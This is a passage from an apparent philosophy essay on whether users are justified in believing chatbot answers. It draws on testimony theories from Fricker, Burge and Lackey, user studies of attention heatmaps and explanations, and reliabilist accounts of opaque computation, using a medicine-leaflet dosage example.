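If the rates are equal, the pattern has no effect, however striking it looks. A yes-or-no signal with rates of 80% and 30% has an AUROC of 0.75, and one with rates of 60% and 45% has an AUROC of 0.575. Attention-based detectors have often reached 0.75 on the tasks they were trained for, but several fell below 0.7 on new tasks or new models. Rates of 80% and 30% are therefore realistic for a detector on the tasks it was trained for, but on new tasks or models the rates may be closer to 60% and 45%.

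### What a signal adds to a known track record

The last row of the table describes a good chatbot, which gives 950 true answers and 50 false ones in every 1,000. The pattern is missing from 190 of the true answers and 35 of the false ones, so an answer without it is still 84% likely to be true, even though the pattern is as informative as it was in the first row. A user who investigated every answer without the pattern would catch 35 of the 50 errors, but more than five out of six of her investigations would be unnecessary. That is little trouble if investigating means opening a leaflet, but if she has to pay a specialist, she might prefer to live with the errors.

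Suppose she will act on an answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be true. If the pattern appears with 80% of true answers and 30% of false ones, it can change her decision only when the chatbot is right between about 77% and 97% of the time. Below 77%, the answer falls short of 90% even with the pattern. Above 97%, she can act on the answer with or without it. The pattern is therefore most useful for chatbots of middling reliability, provided she knows how reliable the chatbot is.

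The track record should also cover questions like the user's, because a signal may add nothing to what she already knows about them. Imagine a chatbot that gets 90% of easy questions right and 50% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The good pattern appears with 80% of its answers to easy questions and 30% of its answers to hard ones, whether or not those answers are true. In a test that mixed the questions, seeing the pattern would raise the chance that an answer was true from 70% to 79%, so the pattern would look informative. But a user who knew her question was hard would have a 50% chance of a true answer with or without the pattern. A developer who wants to show that a signal is useful should therefore test it on questions of similar difficulty.

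A known track record may even make monitoring unnecessary. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, argues this about human speakers. Social norms make people far more likely to tell the truth than not, so a hearer who accepts what she is told without monitoring will mostly form true beliefs. Herbert also draws on lie-detection research to argue that monitoring is reliable only where blind trust would be too. If reliability is what justifies a belief, monitoring is not required. By the same reasoning, a user could trust a chatbot that was right 95% of the time without checking the heatmap.

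Herbert rejects the possible reply that a belief is justified only if the method behind it is more reliable than the available alternatives. That requirement does seem too demanding, since a user with a 95% reliable chatbot would lose her justification as soon as someone offered her a display that raised the figure to 98%. Herbert's argument is harder to apply to chatbots in another respect, because they have no reputation to lose and nobody can assume from social norms that they are accurate, so someone has to measure their accuracy.

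The challenge also applies to people who defend monitoring on grounds of reliability. Fricker requires the hearer to be able to defend her belief, so a reliable chatbot is not enough if the user doesn't know it is reliable. But a user who knows that it gets 95% of leaflet questions right can already cite that as a positive reason to believe the answer, without inspecting anything.

Inspection can still help explain how a chatbot produces its answers, which a record can't do. Fricker thinks explaining why a speaker said something is a better guide than extrapolating from her past accuracy, and should take precedence when the two conflict. Suppose the chatbot answered 95% of test questions correctly because it had memorised the doses of popular brands, and the user's medicine went on sale last month. Its record would be a bad guide to this answer, but only someone who knew how it produced its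 earlier answers would realise this.

DuVall imagines two laboratories that publish equally accurate research, one of which makes all its decisions with a magic 8-ball. DuVall concludes that reliability isn't enough for trust and that the process matters too. That is right when the record is short, because the accuracy could be luck. But if the 8-ball laboratory had been accurate for thirty years, it would be odd to disbelieve its next result. It would be sensible to suspect that something other than the 8-ball explained its accuracy, and to want to know what that was before relying on the laboratory in a new field.

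### Testimony about the error rates

The user can't see on her screen how often the pattern accompanies true and false answers. She will usually have to learn the rates from the developer or a research paper, which means relying on testimony again. If she asks why she should believe the developer, someone may point her to an auditor's report, which is also testimony. This is the same regress as with Alice, Bill and Carly.

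The signal fails for almost every user under the strict rule that reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. It probably fails for the researchers too, because they scored their detectors against reference answers written by other people or against the verdicts of another language model, and few of them can have confirmed those answers themselves. But it is reasonable to doubt the rule, since it would also deny most people a good reason to trust a thermometer, whose accuracy they accept on the manufacturer's word.

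Fricker's own condition is milder. She says hearers avoid circularity if they establish a speaker's reliability without relying on that speaker's testimony. A pharmacist's report on the chatbot would meet this condition, but the chatbot's own statement that it is 95% confident would not. The developer's figures are a harder case because the company, though distinct from the chatbot, built it and profits when people trust it. A user would want some further reason to believe those figures, such as similar results from testers the company doesn't pay.

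Attention signals have not been tested in everyday use the way thermometers have. Millions of people have used thermometers, and they soon notice a faulty one because its reading doesn't match another thermometer's or how cold the room feels. An accurate thermometer also stays accurate when its owner takes it from the kitchen to the garden, whereas attention signals can become much less accurate when the task or model changes. A user can legitimately learn an instrument's error rates from someone else, but the rates have to be for the instrument she is using, and a rate published for last year's model may not be.

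She could also avoid the regress by testing the chatbot herself, which works well for measuring its accuracy. If she asks 100 questions about leaflets she can read and it gets 95 right, its true accuracy on such questions is probably between 89% and 98%. The signal's error rates are much harder to measure, because she has to see how often the pattern appears with false answers, and a good chatbot gives few of them. If 5% of its answers were false, she would need about 300 questions to collect 15 false answers. If the pattern appeared with five of those, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. Personal checks can therefore give an ordinary user a decent reason to trust a chatbot, but they can't easily show her how reliable its heatmap is. They also cover only the sort of question she tried, which was Magnus's objection to testing a chatbot on familiar topics.

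### What people do with maps and explanations

Experiments give little sign that people can tell a language model's good answers from its bad ones by looking at an attention map and judging whether it makes sense. If users could do this, Fricker would allow them to rely on that judgment without numbers.

*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) studied a model that read a sentence and classified one party's attitude towards another. The researchers trained its attention to match the words that human annotators had marked as showing the attitude. In about 700 judgements, crowd workers called the resulting attention maps sensible 93.3% of the time, compared with 87.9% for maps from a version without this training. The researchers then masked each word in turn to find the one that most affected the model's confidence. In the trained version, the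 words ranked above that one held 69% of the attention on average, whereas a random ranking would have put about 50% above it. So people found the maps convincing even though they were worse than chance at picking out the word that mattered most.

On another dataset, where the annotators had marked fewer than two words per sentence on average, the same training did make attention faithful. The share of attention above the most influential word fell from 78% to 10% when the model was right. The crowd workers saw only sentences from the first dataset that both versions had classified correctly, so the study did not test whether people can spot a wrong answer from its attention map.

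Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested something closer to what a reductionist cares about, which is whether people can predict when a model will be right. They divided 180 people into nine groups and showed them how a model classified photographs of birds. One group saw no explanations, five saw different kinds of heatmap, and three saw other explanations. The researchers then measured two things:

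- justified positive trust, the share of the images the model got right that the participant had expected it to get right
- justified negative trust, the share of the images it got wrong that the participant had expected it to get wrong

The heatmap groups did not differ significantly from the group with no explanations on either measure. Participants did significantly better with explanations based on concepts, such as how much stripes matter for recognising a zebra, and with counterfactual ones, which describe what changes to the image would change the model's answer. In a further test, people rated the competence of three models of different quality, and the heatmaps again gave no advantage.

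The title claims more than the experiment can support. All five kinds of map highlighted regions of an image, and none displayed a language model's attention weights. With about 20 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit. The success of the counterfactual explanations is still suggestive, because they show what the model's answer depends on, while a heatmap leaves the viewer to guess.

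In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) studied people in a position closer to that of the user with her leaflet. Their 136 participants read short passages, each with a question and an answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. Everyone saw eight answers, four of them false. Depending on the group, the passage had highlights from one of two gradient-based methods, highlights made by other people, a highlight on the answer alone, or no highlights. Other groups read written explanations. The researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI.

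Participants accepted 95% of the 544 correct answers and 48% of the 544 false ones, even though they had the passage in front of them. They judged 79% of the answers correctly without highlights, 81% with one gradient-based method, 73% with the other, and 72% with human highlights, but these differences were not statistically significant. They rated the human highlights as more helpful than the machine ones, but did no better with them. Those who trusted the AI more tended to perform worse (a correlation of −0.38), partly because half the answers were false, so doubting them was often correct. Participants' confidence in their own judgements correlated only weakly with whether they were right (0.15).

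Pafla and colleagues suspect an "explanation confirmation bias", in which people think well of a map when it highlights the words they would have highlighted themselves. They noticed this in themselves while preparing the study. Their maps did not use attention weights, the passages were under 200 words, and the groups were too small to rule out minor effects. Highlights might save a reader a lot of searching in a forty-page document, and the researchers recommend offering them for that purpose without calling them explanations.

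*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which did not involve model internals. The experiment gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from an invented AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation (a paragraph of supporting detail), and some with links to sources. The last column below averages participants' accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong.

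| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Accuracy was low throughout partly because the researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study, so Theta's wrong answers often looked more plausible than its right ones.

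Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. So people do notice some signs of error and respond to them as Fricker says they should, but most still accepted the wrong answer after seeing a contradictory explanation.

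Sources seem to help because they let people check the claim itself, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When people opened a source for a wrong answer, their accuracy was 37%, compared with 24% when they didn't, so most still kept the wrong answer. These links were real and mostly accurate, and worse ones could make an answer look better supported than it is.

In an earlier part of the project, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. Many, especially those who knew little about language models, took its explanations as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Kim and colleagues point out that nobody can check whether the explanations are faithful without access to the model's internals. A heatmap looks even more like a view of those internals, and would probably encourage the same assumption.

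### Who gains a reason

Fricker requires that the hearer have the reasons and be able to use them. A detector's error rates give the user no reason to believe the chatbot if they appear only in a paper she has never read. A heatmap alone doesn't give her one either. If someone challenged her belief, she could say that the map looked right, but she would have no good grounds for thinking that a map's looking right to her is a sign of a true answer. The studies suggest that it may well not be, and that her own confidence would be a poor guide.

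A tested attention score could give a user better reasons for trust if it came with a statement she could understand, such as "Of 1,000 answers about medicine leaflets with this score, 860 were correct." If she had reason to trust whoever did the counting, and the statement was about the current version of the chatbot, she would meet Fricker's standard, although she might decide that 86% isn't accurate enough to rely on for a dose. Like almost everyone, she would still not meet the strict version of reductionism. A plain accuracy figure of 86% for questions like hers would give her equally good reasons without an attention score.

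The people who run the tests are in the best position. A developer, or a hospital pharmacist who has checked a few hundred answers, has seen for herself how often the chatbot is right. If she also has access to the model, she can alter its inputs or internal values to find out what its answers depend on. That gives her some idea of where its track record will stop being a good guide. Her reasons cover the models and questions she has tested, and she can pass them on only through testimony.

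An ordinary user can do a small part of this without seeing the model's internals, by changing the number in the dosage line and asking again. If the answer changes to match, she knows without taking anyone's word for it that the figure comes from that line. She can run this test even if she can't read the leaflet's language, but she still won't know whether the line was about adults.

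## Whether default trust extends to models, and what inspection adds

Reductionists think a user needs error rates, and reasons to believe whoever measured them, before she is justified in believing "1,200 mg". Anti-reductionists ask for much less, because they think people have a presumptive right to believe what others tell them. But they base this right on facts about human nature, language or reason that may not hold for a chatbot.

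### Reid's paired dispositions

Reid thought people have matching dispositions to speak the truth and to believe what others say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a third, some sense of when not to trust a speaker. Together, these dispositions make testimony resemble perception. People don't have to prove that their eyes are reliable before believing what they see, and Reid thought something similar was true of believing what others say.

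People tend to believe what they are told, and they still do when they talk to a chatbot, but the chatbot may lack the matching disposition to speak truly. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues argue in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that some features of chatbots encourage belief and can lead some users to trust the output more than they should. Chatbots call themselves "I", answer follow-up questions, and may display a reply word by word as if someone were typing.

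One reply is that models acquire a tendency to tell the truth from people, because they learn from text whose writers were mostly trying to get things right. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) accepts part of this, agreeing that the effects of past testimony and correction can survive training and make a model's outputs more accurate. Once training ends, though, a new fact cannot affect the output unless it reaches the model through something like a search tool or an uploaded document. If a manufacturer lowered a drug's dose limit last month, a pharmacist would probably hear about it, but a chatbot's answer from memory would not reflect the change. So how closely a chatbot resembles Reid's truthful speaker depends on what it can consult for the task, and the user has to find that out.

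Petruzella (2025) points out in *The Inconsistency Critique* that people already treat chatbots much like speakers. They argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed when they are evasive. He thinks this practice obliges people to evaluate chatbots' statements without prejudice, including those about their own inner states, but not to give them high credence. The practice is good evidence that people are disposed to believe chatbots, but no evidence that chatbots tend to be right.

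### Coady's argument from interpretation

C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony* (1992) argues that a community's reports must match the facts to a considerable degree for anyone to recognise them as reports. Suppose an anthropologist visits a community whose reports, as she translates them, are always false. Whenever someone makes the sound she has translated as "There is a tree", there is no tree. She would have no reason to keep that translation, and eventually no reason to think these people were making reports. On this argument, Hume could not have discovered by observation that testimony was generally worthless.

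Even for human speakers, this argument supports only a general presumption, which is compatible with many errors about drug doses. For chatbots, it does not support even that. The words "maximum daily dose" get their meaning from how people use them, so a program that filled in a random number after them would produce sentences that were intelligible but nearly all false. Reynolds makes a related point that even if recent arguments succeed in showing that a model's words can have meaning and reference, they do not show that the system can detect and repair a new mistake. "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" means the same thing whether it comes from a calibrated laboratory test or from a model that produces the number because it is typical of such reports.

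### Burge's Acceptance Principle

Tyler Burge gave a more ambitious defence in "Content Preservation" (1993). His Acceptance Principle holds that a person is entitled to accept a statement that she understands and that someone presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs the argument for it:

1. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source.
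2. A rational source is a sign of truth, because rational beings generally form true beliefs and correct their errors.
3. So an intelligible statement is a sign of truth.

These signs can mislead, but Burge thinks we can know a priori, without gathering evidence about speakers, that they are signs. His argument also isn't limited to human beings. As Graham notes, it would apply equally to a Martian.

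The obvious objection is that rational people lie when it suits them. Burge answers that reason has the function of presenting the truth regardless of the speaker's interests. A liar may act rationally in one sense, but she uses her reason against this function. Hearers may presume that a speaker is not doing this unless they have some sign of it.

Graham grants the Acceptance Principle for the sake of argument but rejects this derivation. Something can have a function without fulfilling it reliably. The mechanism that makes rabbits run from danger may produce more false alarms than true ones and still keep enough rabbits alive. Graham also points out that much of what people tell others comes from perception. Burge once held that perception must be reliable in normal conditions but later gave that up. If we cannot know a priori that perception is reliable, it is hard to see how we could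 know a priori that reports that depend on it are reliable.

Language models also raise a difficulty for the first premise. Burge holds that meaningful statements presuppose "some source in a system of cognitive and practical interactions with the world". The people who wrote the training text are such a source, but perhaps none of them wrote the sentence on the user's screen, so their rationality is weak evidence that it is true. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) distinguishes two entitlements in Burge's theory, one to rely on one's own understanding and one to rely on the rationality of the source. The user plainly has the first when she reads "1,200 mg". She can't tell from the output's fluency whether she has the second, because developers train models to produce the kind of sentences that rational people write.

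Burge's theory also has the odd consequence that a hearer may be entitled to believe a chatbot only while she doesn't know that it is one. Burge requires a hearer's way of forming beliefs to be reliable only in normal conditions, which for language, on Graham's reading, are the conditions in which people evolved and learned to speak. If conditions change and she has no reason to notice, she keeps her entitlement. So someone who mistakes a pharmacy's chatbot for a member of staff could be entitled to believe it, while a user who knows that it is a chatbot arguably has a reason to think that conditions are no longer normal. Defeaters often work this way, though. The factory visitor was justified in believing that the widgets were red until he learned about the lamps.

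### Burge on computer proofs

Tyler Burge later extended his work on relying on others' words to computer-aided mathematics, according to his entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His 1998 paper "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" concerns cases like the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s with a program that checked more than 1,800 cases, far too many to do by hand. Some philosophers concluded that mathematicians now knew a theorem by experiment, because they relied on evidence that the computer was reliable.

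Burge disagreed, holding that mathematicians can be entitled to rely on a computer's output in the same way they rely on memory. A mathematician halfway through a long proof relies on her memory of having established an earlier step, without first testing that memory and inferring that the step is probably sound. Burge held that she is entitled to do this unless she has reason for doubt. A thermometer reading is different, because reading a temperature isn't reasoning.

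This is the most direct precedent for default trust in a machine, but it is hard to extend to language models. Appel and Haken knew what their program did at each step because it followed a procedure they could have followed themselves with enough time. Philosophers who accept Burge's view of that case have denied that the view covers neural networks, whose developers cannot give a comparable account of the steps. They allow one indirect route to trust, in which a network writes a proof and a simple, well-understood program checks it. In the leaflet example, a calculator could confirm that six times 200 is 1,200, but no such program could confirm that six was the right number for this user.

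Appel and Haken could say which rule their program was applying and why the rule was valid. One could see inspection as an attempt to make a language model more like their program, but an attention map falls far short of this because it shows only how heavily the model weighted each token.

### Trust based on the function of communication

If testimony is reliable only as a matter of fact, a presumptive right to believe it could rest on the facts that make it reliable. Graham's rabbit example uses a view of functions on which an effect is something's function if producing that effect explains why the thing is there. Communication could have the function of informing people in this sense. People keep telling each other things, and believing them, because the exchange informs them often enough to be worth continuing. A hearer who accepts what she is told would then be using a capacity for its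 purpose, and the capacity would be reliable because of how human social life happens to work.

Whether default trust extends to a chatbot depends on what its training selected for. Early training rewards a model for predicting text. Later training may reward answers that people like or answers that are correct. Butlin and Viebahn think that rewarding correct answers could give outputs the function of describing things. Reynolds expects training on human preferences to improve a model's conversational skill before its factual accuracy.

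Having the function of informing would not be enough to justify default trust in a chatbot, since the rabbit's alarm has that function and is still unreliable. The chatbot would also have to be right most of the time on questions like the user's. If it were, a functional account could allow her to believe it by default, even if she had no idea how it was trained. This seems the most promising ground for default trust in a model, but it depends entirely on facts that someone would have to measure.

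### Proposals for generative AI

Philosophers in this tradition have begun to write about chatbots. In the programme of UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), John Greco describes four accounts of how people might gain knowledge from generative AI. They treat the system as an external instrument, an artificial agent, part of an extended agent that includes the user, or a member of a group agent. He suggests that different accounts may suit different technologies. A presumptive right to believe testimony would fit the artificial-agent account best. At the same conference, Graham examined Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's argument that chatbots have minds and perform full speech acts. If that argument is right, chatbots would be much closer to Burge's rational sources.

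Ted Mark's proposal there fits the leaflet especially well. He treats a language model as a reporter of what another speaker would say. On his view, a user is justified in believing the output if that speaker is an authority on the matter and has asserted the claim, the model reliably reports the assertion, and the user justifiably believes that it does so. The manufacturer would then be the testifier. An anti-reductionist could claim a presumptive right to trust the manufacturer while still requiring reasons to trust the chatbot's report of the leaflet.

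In *Hinges and AI*, Coliva (2026) uses an idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared some of our commitments to the hinges on which a door turns. Inquiry depends on these commitments, so it can't begin by testing them. Coliva argues that "hinge trust" of this kind, which has no moral overtones, explains people's trust in AI better than accounts based on personal relationships do. But Coliva separates trust, an attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of what people trust. Hinge trust could explain why a user believes her chatbot without question, but that would not show that the chatbot deserves her trust.

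### The alien notebook

Reductionists have long objected that a presumptive right to believe testimony makes people gullible. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of Jennifer Lackey's best-known example, a person sees some aliens drop a notebook. It seems to be in English, and it describes hungry tigers eating some of the aliens' friends. She has no evidence that this is false, but no reason to believe it either, since she doesn't know whether aliens usually tell the truth or whether the notebook is a diary or a novel. Believing it would be irrational, so the absence of defeaters can't be enough to justify believing testimony.

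The example is a problem for anyone who wants to extend the right to chatbots. Burge's argument applies to any rational source, so it seems to cover the aliens as well as people. An account based on human social life can exclude the aliens, but then it also excludes chatbots, unless someone shows that chatbots are reliable for some other reason. An untested chatbot is rather like the notebook, because its text looks like testimony but the reader doesn't know how often such text is true.

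The usual reply is to require more of the hearer. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson hold that she must both lack defeaters and watch for them, so that she would notice signs of trouble if there were any. Fricker requires similar monitoring, but to give the hearer a basis for judging the speaker trustworthy. Goldberg and Henderson's hearer already has the right to believe the speaker and monitors to keep it.

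DuVall argues that this reply fails for language models. Users have no tone of voice or body language to judge. They also can't ask themselves whether they would have reached the same belief, which is a useful check on other people because they form beliefs in similar ways. And a user who thinks about how the chatbot produced its answer, by choosing tokens according to their probability, may find that this is a defeater for trusting the answer.

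That last claim is hasty, because describing a mechanism undercuts an answer only if there is reason to think that such a mechanism produces many errors. Describing a pharmacist's brain as cells exchanging electrical signals gives no reason to doubt her advice. DuVall is right, though, that users have lost some familiar warning signs, and a display of the model's internals might replace them. If a warning does appear when the chatbot ignores a user's leaflet, and she would notice it, she meets Goldberg and Henderson's condition to that extent.

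### When a bad pattern is a defeater

If the presumptive right extends to the user's chatbot, she is justified in believing "1,200 mg" before she inspects anything, and inspection can only leave that justification intact or remove it. She might look and find that the heatmap is bright over the storage instructions and blank over the dosage line.

Whether a bad pattern is a defeater depends partly on how one defines the term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires a defeater to indicate that the statement is false or unlikely to be true. By that definition, a bad pattern from a good chatbot often isn't one, since in an earlier example an answer without the reassuring pattern was still 84% likely to be true. If weakening the warrant is enough, a fall from 95% to 84% counts, and for a question about a medicine, 84% is low enough to justify checking the leaflet. Burge weighs the entitlement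 against "stronger reasons not to", which also leaves room for doubts of different strengths.

But a user can also have a defeater for the chatbot's testimony even when its answer is probably true. Suppose she knows that 1,200 mg is the usual limit for this kind of painkiller, and then learns that her upload failed. The answer is still probably true, given what she already knew, but she has lost the warrant she got from being told, since the chatbot had no leaflet to report on. If this brand had an unusual limit, her background knowledge would mislead her and the chatbot's agreement would not protect her. The failed upload is an undercutting defeater, and a bad attention pattern would be one too if it really showed that the model had not used the leaflet.

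An alarming pattern can also be misleading, in which case inspection does harm. In an example of Lackey's, an eye doctor wrongly tells a woman that some drops have made her vision unreliable. She ignores him, sees a badger in the car park, and later tells a friend. The friend, who never heard the doctor's warning, comes to know that there was a badger. Had he heard it, he would have had a reason to doubt a good report. Similarly, a user who sees a bright patch that is only an attention sink may give up a justified true belief. How often this happens depends on how many of the chatbot's true answers come with alarming maps, which is another reason to measure that number before showing anyone the maps.

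### Learning that heatmaps are unfaithful

Now suppose the user reads that attention maps often misrepresent what a model relied on. This undercuts the explanation that the model used the dosage line. Whether it also undercuts her belief about the dose depends on what she based that belief on.

Suppose she learns that the map is unreliable. If she believed the chatbot by default and glanced at the map out of curiosity, she loses only the explanation, because her warrant never came from the map. If the map was her only reason for believing the answer, she has lost that reason. In an intermediate case, she began to doubt the chatbot because a friend told her that it ignores uploaded documents, then set the doubt aside when she saw the bright dosage line. Her friend's warning is now as strong a reason for doubt as it was before she saw the map.

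If attention maps are poor evidence of what information a model used, then how a map looks gives little reason either to trust or to distrust the model's testimony. The exception is a map that someone has tested as a signal of error.

If the chatbot had falsely written "I took this from the dosage line" in its answer, that might suggest it makes things up, just as a witness who misstates how she knows something gives the jury a reason to doubt the rest of her evidence. But the developer's software draws the heatmap, which is not part of the answer, so a misleading heatmap reflects mainly on the developer.

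### The user who does not look

A user who could have opened the heatmap but didn't may have missed a defeater. Evidence she already has can defeat her belief without her noticing, but it is less clear whether evidence she could easily have obtained can too. On a strict view, her justification depends only on the evidence she has, so at worst she was careless. On a more demanding view, people can lose justification by neglecting evidence they should have gathered, like a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the patient's list of allergies.

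The demanding view is more plausible for the doctor, because checking is part of her job, the list is easy to read, and she would have learned what she needed to know from it. An ordinary heatmap doesn't give its user the information she needs. She can't be at fault for ignoring a display that she had no good way of interpreting and that might have scared her into giving up a true belief.

If the chatbot displayed a red light that tests had shown to come on for most of its wrong answers and few of its right ones, however, a user who covered it with tape would be at fault, like a driver who taped over the oil light. She would also fail Goldberg and Henderson's condition, because she would have gone on believing whether or not the light was on. The fault would be greater for a hospital pharmacist checking other people's doses than for someone settling a bet. The better an internal signal is,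 the less a user can claim a right to believe without looking at it, so developers who add a good signal change what their users ought to do.

### Known hallucination rates

Most users have heard that chatbots make things up. Heersmink and colleagues suggest that trust should match trustworthiness, and one could argue that published error rates remove default trust altogether. Anti-reductionists would then agree with everyone else that users need reasons to trust a chatbot.

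A known error rate need not be a defeater (a reason to withdraw trust), because human speakers also make errors at some rate. Someone who knew that a chatbot got 2% of questions about medicine leaflets wrong could still reasonably believe its answers. An error rate of 40% would be a reason not to take its word for a dose. The rate is relevant only if it applies to the current system and the kind of question being asked.

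A presumption of trust is for people who don't know how reliable their source is. A user who knows that a chatbot gets 85% of questions of a given kind right should be about 85% confident in its answer to one of them, unless she has further evidence about that case. It would be odd for her to ignore the figure and claim a general right to believe what she is told.

A good internal signal can restore some of the user's confidence if it addresses her particular reason for doubting. The factory visitor would stop doubting that a widget was red if he learned that the lamps over it were off. Similarly, evidence that the chatbot's answer changed when someone altered the leaflet would remove the user's worry that it didn't receive the leaflet, but wouldn't reduce a worry that it misreads tables. The general worry that chatbots hallucinate covers several kinds of failure, and a signal can remove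 the worry only about the kinds it can detect. The detector that gave low uncertainty scores to popular misconceptions, for example, would not reduce the doubt about confident errors.

To use a signal like this, the user has to know its error rates. Anti-reductionism helps her more here than it does with the chatbot itself. Unlike a strict reductionist, an anti-reductionist may by default believe the testers' reports of those rates, because the presumptive right was meant for people making statements to other people. She would still have to consider defeaters, such as the developer's interest in good results. She can therefore have positive reasons for trusting a machine that depend on testimony she accepted without positive reasons.

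### Lackey's hybrid account

Lackey's own view combines parts of both theories. She asks the hearer for some positive reasons, which need only be strong enough to make it not irrational to rely on the speaker. The speaker has to supply the rest by being reliable. DuVall lists the full set of conditions for knowing something from testimony:

- the hearer believes the statement because of its content
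- the testimony is reliable
- the hearer is a reliable or properly functioning recipient of testimony
- the environment is suitable for receiving reliable testimony
- the hearer has no undefeated defeaters
- the hearer has appropriate positive reasons for accepting the testimony

Applying Lackey's account to a chatbot goes beyond what she intended, since she excludes machines, but the extension is natural because her theory doesn't require speakers to believe what they say. The account also treats chatbots differently from the alien notebook, because the finder of the notebook knows nothing about alien reports, while most users know roughly what chatbots are good at from their own experience and other people's.

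DuVall thinks language models fail the condition about the environment. In Lackey's example, Marvin asks a passer-by, Alfred, which city he is in, and Alfred correctly says Smithville. Marvin doesn't know that Alfred is the only honest person in the city and that anyone else would have lied. His belief is true, but only by luck. DuVall argues that asking a chatbot is like this because models have proved unreliable on so many topics, and cites studies from 2023 to 2025. Nikolaj Pedersen, in the UC Irvine programme, similarly argues that many true beliefs people get from AI are not knowledge because they are unsafe, meaning roughly that they could too easily have been false. But his argument draws on cases where changes invisible to people make a program misclassify an image.

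DuVall's comparison of chatbots to Smithville, a city full of liars, depends on what counts as the environment. If a chatbot is bad at case law but excellent at reading leaflets, the comparison doesn't fit someone who asks it only about leaflets. It would fit better if a user picked one of fifty medical chatbots at random and happened to get the only good one.

DuVall also grants that the hearer meets the condition of being a reliable recipient of testimony, which seems generous. Lackey describes a man so infatuated with his friend that he would believe anything the friend said, whatever the evidence against it. He doesn't gain knowledge even when the friend is right. Few users are that credulous, but Pafla and colleagues' participants accepted nearly half of the false answers even though they had the relevant passage in front of them.

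On this account, inspection contributes less than its advocates hope. Looking at a chatbot doesn't make it more reliable. Users also rarely need a heatmap to have positive reasons for trusting it, since ordinary experience can supply the modest reasons Lackey requires. A display could reveal defeaters if someone had tested it. It could also help users pick out reliable testimony in an unfavourable environment. Marvin's choice of Alfred would not have been lucky if he could have recognised honest people by, say, a badge that only they wore. A tested internal score could do the same for someone choosing among fifty chatbots, or among the answers of one that was right only some of the time.

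## What kind of internal access could warrant trust

Long before chatbots existed, scientists relied on machines whose work they couldn't check. A climate simulation performs far more calculations than anyone could follow, yet researchers believe its results and seem justified in doing so. If they are, a user might also be justified in believing a chatbot's answer of "1,200 mg" without any access to the model's internals.

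### Reliability without inspection

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know every element of it that bears on whether its result is justified. Nobody can survey every step of a large simulation, but Durán and Formanek argue in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that people can still be justified in believing its result. Their theory, computational reliabilism, says the belief is justified if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an example from Alvin Goldman, who developed the general form of reliabilism. If a reliable espresso machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's is more likely to be good than if an unreliable machine had made today's by luck.

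Durán and Formanek add to Goldman's theory the requirement that researchers be able to give reasons for trusting the methods they use to establish reliability. They name four sources of evidence for reliability. The first combines verification, which checks that a program correctly solves the intended mathematical model, with validation, which compares the program's results with measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which examines whether several different models agree. The third is a history of successes and failures, and the fourth is expert judgement, which they consider weak on its own.

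*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning, but some of these sources don't transfer well to a chatbot. No equation defines the right answer to a question about a leaflet, so verification can show little more than that the software does the transformer's arithmetic correctly. Agreement between chatbots is also weaker evidence than agreement between independently built simulations, because chatbots learn from much of the same text. The main remaining sources are tests against known answers, a track record, and scrutiny by other people. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes public debate, stress tests and audits among the theory's signs of reliability.

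Humphreys objected that the number of errors isn't all that matters. Suppose a chatbot answers 9,999 dosage questions out of 10,000 correctly and once answers 12,000 mg instead of 1,200. That error barely changes its success rate, but a pharmacist might reasonably stop using it. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that people should first check whether the error recurs when they run the program again under similar conditions. If it doesn't, it was probably bad luck, and they can keep their opinion of the program. If it does, the fault is systematic, and some test they relied on was inadequate, incorrect or missing.

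In one of Durán's examples, NarxCare, a program that assesses patients' prescription records, wrongly flagged a woman for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. A count of the program's past successes would not have explained the error. Investigating it meant finding out what data the program was using, which is a modest kind of inspection. The reply also does little to help the person who receives the answer "12,000 mg", since she has to suspect an error before she can investigate it.

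### Human experts are opaque too

Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that demanding full transparency holds AI to a higher standard than human science. Peters is responding to the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who holds that scientists have no rational basis for trusting a colleague's use of an opaque program, because the colleague can't answer for how it classified the data. Peters replies that human minds are opaque too, so if trust required full transparency, nobody could trust any scientist. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan can point to the amyloid plaques, describe her training on thousands of scans and cite her past accuracy. These are strong reasons to believe her, even though irrelevant features may have influenced her unconsciously.

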